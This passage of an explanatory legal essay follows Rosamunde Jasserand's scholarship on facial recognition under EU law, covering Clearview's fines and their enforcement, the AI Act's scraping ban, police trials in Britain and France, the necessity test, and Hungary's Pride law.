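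Clearview defended the templates by arguing that the pictures were publicly available. Article 9 allows the use of sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public", but Jasserand read this narrowly, to cover only data that the person disclosed voluntarily and whose later use they should expect. When Marta posted her holiday photograph, she published a picture, not a template. Clearview's software processes every face in the image, including that of a stranger in the background who published nothing. According to Privacy International, CNIL also held that public access is "no general authorisation to re-use" personal data.

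In her 2022 posts, Jasserand argued more simply that because Clearview had no legal ground for collecting the photographs, there was no need to ask whether it had one for the templates. That is enough to show that Clearview acted unlawfully, but it leaves open what a company may do with photographs it obtained lawfully, such as those users upload to a social network.

### May the police search it?

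A BuzzFeed News investigation in 2021 found that police in at least 24 countries had used or tried Clearview. Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police about €250,000 for unlawful processing and for not doing an impact assessment. Belgium's interior minister called police use of Clearview illegal, according to a headline listed in Privacy International's *Not Fine*.

Jasserand based her argument on the European Data Protection Board's assessment. In a Clearview search, police send a suspect's picture to a private company outside the EU, which compares it with a "mass and arbitrarily populated database". The Law Enforcement Directive requires EU or national law to authorise such a search, and the Board seriously doubted that any did.

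Jasserand returned to the problem in 2025 with the French case of Dominique Pelicot, in which police used facial recognition to identify suspects from videos. She asked which software they had used and on what legal basis, and noted that the police had no legal basis for taking images from social media. So even a force that avoids Clearview cannot simply build a similar database.

### Why the fines have had little effect

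The Privacy International page records most of the decisions below. The Dutch authority announced its own fine in September 2024.

| Country | Outcome |
|---|---|
| France | Order to stop and delete data, December 2021; €20 million fine, October 2022; further €5.2 million for disobeying the order, May 2023 |
| Italy | €20 million fine, February 2022 |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million fine, May 2022; quashed in October 2023; ruling on jurisdiction reversed in October 2025 |
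| Greece | €20 million fine and deletion order, July 2022 |
| Austria | Processing found unlawful, May 2023; no fine |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine, September 2024 |

The EU fines against Clearview come to €95.7 million, but European authorities cannot easily collect them. Jasserand explained in 2022 that the United States has no federal law on recognising foreign judgments, so each state decides. According to Biometric Update, she noted that a judgment must be "final, conclusive, and enforceable", and that the European decisions were then still interim or open to appeal. An American court could also object that Clearview had no physical presence in the country that fined it, or that the decision conflicted with public policy.

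Clearview did not contest the Dutch fine in time, so the decision is final. But the model statute that most US states have adopted covers foreign money judgments and excludes fines and other penalties, which is another obstacle to enforcement. Clearview called the fine unenforceable.

European authorities have therefore looked at the people who run Clearview. In 2024 the Dutch authority said it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 NOYB filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could face arrest if they travelled to Europe. A lawsuit in the United States had a more direct effect. Jasserand reported that Clearview stopped selling its product to private companies there after the American Civil Liberties Union sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law.

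### Scraped faces for research

Researchers also rely on pictures from the internet. In Biometric Update's *Datasets driving facial recognition development fueled by data privacy violations*, the researcher Harvey explains that neural networks created unprecedented demand for facial data, which the internet supplied. Google's research database held more than 500 million pictures of over 10 million people, according to a 2015 paper that Jasserand cited in her thesis.

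In *Research, the GDPR, and Mega Biometric Training Datasets*, Jasserand (2022) accepted that researchers need very large biometric datasets and cannot realistically obtain everyone's consent, but concluded that the GDPR makes it "rather difficult" for researchers in the EU to build them from social media. The GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose of collection, but researchers still need a legal ground, and the exception for research on sensitive data depends on EU or national law.

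She had hoped the Data Governance Act, an EU law that encourages people to donate data for the public good, would help, but she called it a missed opportunity. She worried that researchers might train their systems outside the EU, on datasets that EU data protection law does not cover. Europeans whose faces were in those datasets would then get no extra protection, and European laboratories would lose the work.

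### The AI Act's ban on scraping

Jasserand traced the AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping, Article 5(1)(e), to the practices of Clearview and PimEyes, another face search engine. According to the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover databases that researchers use only to train or test models without identifying anyone.

Jasserand called the scope of Article 5(1)(e) limited. It protects only facial images, so a company could scrape voices from podcasts without breaching it. It covers creating or expanding a database, but not using an existing one. A detective who searches a database that a company has already built by scraping does not breach it, but the company would if it added new faces in the same way for the EU market.

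The ban may also not cover Clearview's current business. If Clearview scrapes Marta's photograph but sells searches only to American police, it neither sells in the EU nor produces output used there, so the AI Act does not apply. The GDPR still applies if the company monitors her behaviour in the EU. The main obstacle for European police who want to search the existing database is still the LED's requirement of a legal basis and strict necessity.

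## Does the AI Act justify police facial recognition in public places?

Jasserand argues that the AI Act does not justify police facial recognition in public places, because the EU's legislators allowed it without showing that the police need it or that less intrusive methods would fail. British police experiments in 2018 first drew her to the subject, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition use in public spaces under the microscope in EAB event*, a report on a workshop about her DATAFACE project.

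### The trials in Britain and France

In *Experiments with facial recognition technologies in public spaces*, Jasserand (2023) cited a survey by the digital rights network EDRi, which found that at least 15 European countries had used or tested facial recognition in public by 2020. She examined whether data protection law was enough to govern trials in the United Kingdom and France, and found gaps.

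London's Metropolitan Police ran ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019. Cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist, and officers decided whether to stop the people the system flagged. Fussey and Murray observed the last six deployments and analysed 42 matches in their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). Officers dismissed 16 matches as not credible and tried to stop the people flagged in the other 26, but lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 matches they checked, 14 were wrong and eight were right.

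No law expressly authorised the London trials, and the police relied mainly on their general common-law powers. Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful, partly because the police had not properly considered alternatives. The watchlists were also out of date, so the system flagged some people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then arrested them for lesser offences.

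In South Wales, the results improved when the police changed their software. Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018), in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition*, reported these figures for live use between June 2017 and March 2018:

| | First algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 2,710 | 146 |
| Confirmed correct | 94 (3%) | 38 (26%) |
| Confirmed wrong | 1,962 (72%) | 72 (50%) |
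| Unknown | 654 (24%) | 36 (25%) |
| Arrests | 4 | 14 |

The force also ran 2,136 retrospective searches against about 450,000 custody photographs, and recorded more than 100 charges by April 2018. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found the live trials unlawful on data protection, equality and human rights grounds, but it did not rule on whether police may use the technology in general. British police have since expanded their use of live facial recognition. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'* lists forces in London, South Wales and nine other areas.

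Nice relied on consent instead. In February 2019 the city tested facial recognition for three days at one entrance to its Carnival, mostly on volunteers. Dubedout (2020) reports in *Safe City Project in Nice Testing Facial Recognition* that the trial was part of a "Safe City" project with €10.9 million in grants. The mayor declared the trial a success, but Yeung and Li (2025) point out in *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'* that only eight volunteers took part in the identity-checking test.

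None of these figures measures how much live facial recognition helps the police. The British forces could not count the wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert, and their arrest counts do not separate out the people officers would have found anyway. Nice tested the technology at a controlled gate, so its results are weak evidence of how it would perform on an open street. Yeung and Li conclude that nobody has systematically tested whether the technology helps police catch the people they are looking for.

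Jasserand proposed three tools for governing such experiments: data protection impact assessments, experimental legislation (temporary laws that permit a trial under set conditions), and regulatory sandboxes (tests of new products supervised by a regulator). France used experimental legislation for the 2024 Paris Olympics. The law allowed software to analyse camera footage for security threats, but without biometric identification (Lawfare, 2024). The government had dropped facial recognition from its plans by November 2022, according to *AI-Assisted Security at the Paris 2024 Olympic Games*. The permission ran until 31 March 2025. Only a new law could extend it, according to CNIL's *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?*. Jasserand also wrote a commentary on these cameras, listed by the University of Groningen as *Securing the Paris 2024 Olympic Games with Smart Surveillance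 Cameras*.

An end date forces legislators to look at a technology again, but they learn little if nobody decided beforehand what would count as success. Yeung and Li want testers to make that decision before they start. The AI Act requires a regulator to approve a plan before anyone tests certain high-risk systems in real conditions, but leaves its details to the Commission.

### What the Act allows

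The Act's ban on live identification by the police covers shops, cinemas and stations as well as streets. National law may make exceptions for three purposes:

- a targeted search for missing persons or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying someone suspected of a serious crime that the Act lists in Annex II and that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

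In her 2025 lecture, Jasserand gave the example of police trying to locate a terrorist suspect near a station after an attack. Police could not use live identification under the first exception to look for a child who might be abducted by a relative, because that exception covers only actual victims.

Retrospective identification is subject to lighter rules under Article 26(10), which will apply from December 2027.

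| | Live police use | Retrospective police use |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned unless national law allows one of the three purposes | Allowed as a high-risk use |
| Suspected offence | Serious crimes in Annex II | Any criminal offence |
| Authorisation | From a judge or independent authority beforehand, or within 24 hours in urgent cases | From a judge or administrative authority, except to identify a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence |
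| Targeting | Only to confirm the identity of a targeted individual, with limits on time and place | Must have a link to an offence, a proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or a specific missing person |
| Records | Police notify regulators of each use; the Commission publishes annual reports | Police record each use in the case file |

In both cases, the police may not take a decision that harms someone solely because the software found a match.

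### What "necessary" means

Jasserand has examined whether the AI Act's rules meet the condition that a restriction on privacy or data protection must be necessary. She assessed the Commission's proposal in *The Future AI Act and Facial Recognition Technologies in Public Spaces* (2023) and the final Act in *Facial Recognition in Public Spaces and the Principle of Necessity* (2025).

Necessity and proportionality are different tests, though courts often treat them as one. A measure is necessary only if no less intrusive method would work equally well. It is proportionate, in the narrow sense, if its benefit outweighs the harm it does. Scanning every face in a station to find a kidnapped child might be proportionate, because so much is at stake, but it would be unnecessary if the police could find the child just as quickly by tracing a phone.

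The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a measure is "necessary in a democratic society". The measure must answer a "pressing social need", be proportionate to its aim, and be supported by relevant and sufficient reasons. It need not be indispensable, but being useful or reasonable is not enough. States make the first assessment and must show that the need exists, but the Court makes the final decision.

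In *S and Marper* (2008), the Court held that the United Kingdom could not indefinitely keep the biometric information of people it had suspected but never convicted. The Court first ruled on police facial recognition in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023). Russian police had used the technology to identify, locate and arrest a peaceful demonstrator in the Moscow underground. The Court found no pressing social need for this, because the technology was highly intrusive, the offence was minor and the police had used the system live. Jasserand calls that outcome logical but says it does not help determine which police uses would meet such a need. She also asks whether a court should settle a political question on which European states are so divided.

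The EU Court of Justice applies a test of "strict necessity". In *Digital Rights Ireland* and *Tele2 Sverige*, its rulings on telecoms records, it examined whether the laws contained enough safeguards. Drawing on the legal scholars Meškić and Samardžić, Jasserand objects that this is not a test of necessity, because the Court did not ask whether a less intrusive measure would have worked. In the first case, Advocate General Cruz Villalón had suggested a "quick freeze", in which the authorities order a company to preserve particular records once they need them. The Court annulled the data retention directive without discussing that option.

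In *Tele2 Sverige*, Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe defended the focus on safeguards, arguing that a measure can stay within what is strictly necessary because safeguards accompany it. He was partly right, since a search for one person with a judge's approval intrudes less than an open-ended search of a crowd. But a judge's approval does not make the software effective or show that ordinary detective work would have failed. The Advocate General also wanted national courts to verify "rigorously" that no other measure could be as effective against serious crime, so he was closer to Jasserand's position than his remarks on safeguards suggest.

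Jasserand wants judges to ask for objective evidence that the chosen measure works and that no less intrusive measure would, rather than come up with alternatives the legislators never considered. But if the legislators considered no alternatives, the court has nothing to compare the measure with. One solution is to put the burden of proof on the legislators, as the human rights court already does when a state claims a pressing social need.

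### Four questions for the legislators

The European Data Protection Supervisor published a toolkit in 2017 for assessing whether a new measure is necessary. It considers safeguards only after the aim, the evidence and the alternatives. Jasserand drew four questions from it about facial recognition in public spaces:

1. What public interest, or which rights of other people, does the technology serve?
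2. Why is that aim "critical for the functioning of society"?
3. Is there scientific evidence that the technology is necessary and effective for that aim?
4. Is it the least intrusive of the equally effective options?

The answer to the first question is yes, because finding victims, preventing attacks and catching people suspected of serious crimes are legitimate aims. On the other questions, the Act offers little more than Recital 33, which states that live use in the three situations is "strictly necessary to achieve a substantial public interest" that outweighs the risks. The recital gives no evidence for this. In 2021, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board had called for a complete ban on remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces.

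The Commission's impact assessment acknowledged facial recognition's "chilling effect" on democracy but accepted its use where strictly necessary and proportionate. The Commission based this position on responses from France, Finland, Denmark and the Czech Republic to a public consultation. Jasserand found no discussion of alternatives in the assessment, the proposal or the Act, and suspects that the exceptions resulted from political will linked to security concerns.

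The British evaluations were available before the Commission published its proposal in 2021, so the legislators had some evidence on the third question. The trials mostly involved searches for wanted people. They showed that the technology could find some of them and that its error rate depended heavily on the software, but not how well it would find a kidnapped child or stop an attack.

A defender of the Act could reply that it does not authorise any live search by itself. Each member state must first legislate, and may allow all, some or none of the exceptions. A judge or independent authority must then decide whether each use is necessary. Jasserand accepts that national laws might supply the missing justification. The authority that approves individual searches is less likely to supply it, because it cannot easily judge whether the technology works in general while handling an urgent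 request about one suspect.

In *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*, the legal scholar Asress Gikay considered the risks of live identification and the merits of the Commission's approach, and concluded that a complete ban "is not the answer". This conclusion is compatible with much of what Jasserand says. Her argument shows that the legislators did not prove their exceptions necessary, which is a weaker claim than saying live use could never be necessary. Evidence from a well-designed trial could satisfy her test, though not someone who objects to scanning crowds on principle.

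### Recorded footage and private cameras

The Act does not explain why retrospective identification should be less risky than live identification. According to Biometric Update, Jasserand said at the DATAFACE workshop that live systems make mass surveillance inevitable because they process everyone who passes, and that retrospective searches depend on constant recording.

The comparison between live and retrospective facial recognition also depends on whose privacy is at stake. Live cameras in South Wales usually compared passers-by with a watchlist of 600 to 800 people, so the intrusion fell mainly on the crowd. A retrospective search there compared one unknown face with 450,000 stored ones, so the intrusion fell mainly on the people in the database. Searching for a face from one short clip may well be less intrusive than a day of live scanning, but that depends on the footage, the database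 and the offence.

The Parliament had proposed a stricter rule that would ban every use except retrospective searches by law enforcement to prosecute specific serious crimes, with a judge's authorisation. The final Act does not limit retrospective searches to serious crimes. Jasserand points out that several member states, including France, already allowed retrospective searches and had an interest in keeping their rules.

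French police can search the TAJ, a criminal records database that covers minor as well as serious offences and held about six million images of suspects and victims in 2019. In 2022 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, found such searches "absolutely necessary" because nobody could compare so many pictures by hand. Jasserand thinks this reasoning is far from the Supervisor's idea of strict necessity. The court considered manual comparison as an alternative but took the size of the database as given. If the police removed victims and people suspected of minor offences, each search would affect fewer people.

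The ban does not cover private companies, even when they identify people live, unless they act on behalf of the police. A shopping centre can therefore use a system for its own security that the police could not use there to prevent crime. The Act classes such systems as high-risk because errors can lead to discrimination, but Jasserand notes that it gives no reason for permitting them.

Data protection law can be enough to stop a private system. In February 2021 CNIL warned a French sports club that wanted to use facial recognition to keep out people with stadium bans. The plan breached the GDPR and French data protection law, according to *CNIL warns a French Sports Club against Using Facial Recognition*. Jasserand published a commentary on the case, *Yellow Card to a French Football Club*.

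### Hungary's law on Pride marches

In March 2025 Hungary banned assemblies that breach its child protection law, including Pride events. Participants could be fined, and the police could identify them using the country's CCTV network. In her lecture that June, Jasserand asked whether this was lawful under the AI Act, data protection law and fundamental rights, and whether the police would identify people live or afterwards. She did not answer these questions, but much of the answer follows from the rules she had set out.

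Hungarian police breach the AI Act if they identify marchers live. Jasserand gives identifying and locating protesters as an example of a banned police use, and attending a march fits none of the three exceptions. Hungary might argue that a fine for attending is not a criminal penalty, so the police would not be acting for law enforcement purposes. That argument is weak because the preamble to the Law Enforcement Directive treats "criminal offence" as a concept of EU law, whatever label a country uses.

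If the police search recordings of a march a week later, the ban on live identification does not apply. Article 26(10) will require a link to a criminal offence, but the offence need not be serious, so a country could create the link by making attendance an offence. The Parliament's version would have prevented this. The Act also leaves unclear which rules apply if the police search half an hour later, while people are still marching. Identification counts as live if it happens "without any significant delay", but the Act does not set a number of minutes.

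Fundamental rights are a stronger obstacle to a later search. Like Glukhin, the marchers would be peaceful demonstrators accused of a minor offence. Hungary could point out that the Strasbourg court also relied on the live use of the technology in his case. But people may stay away from a march whether they expect the police to identify them that afternoon or the following week. Attendance at Pride may also suggest a person's sexual orientation, which EU law treats as sensitive even when data reveal it only indirectly.

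Protecting children is a legitimate aim, so Hungary could answer the first of Jasserand's four questions. It would then need evidence that identifying adults who have marched protects any child. It would also have to explain why officers at the march could not ask people for their names.
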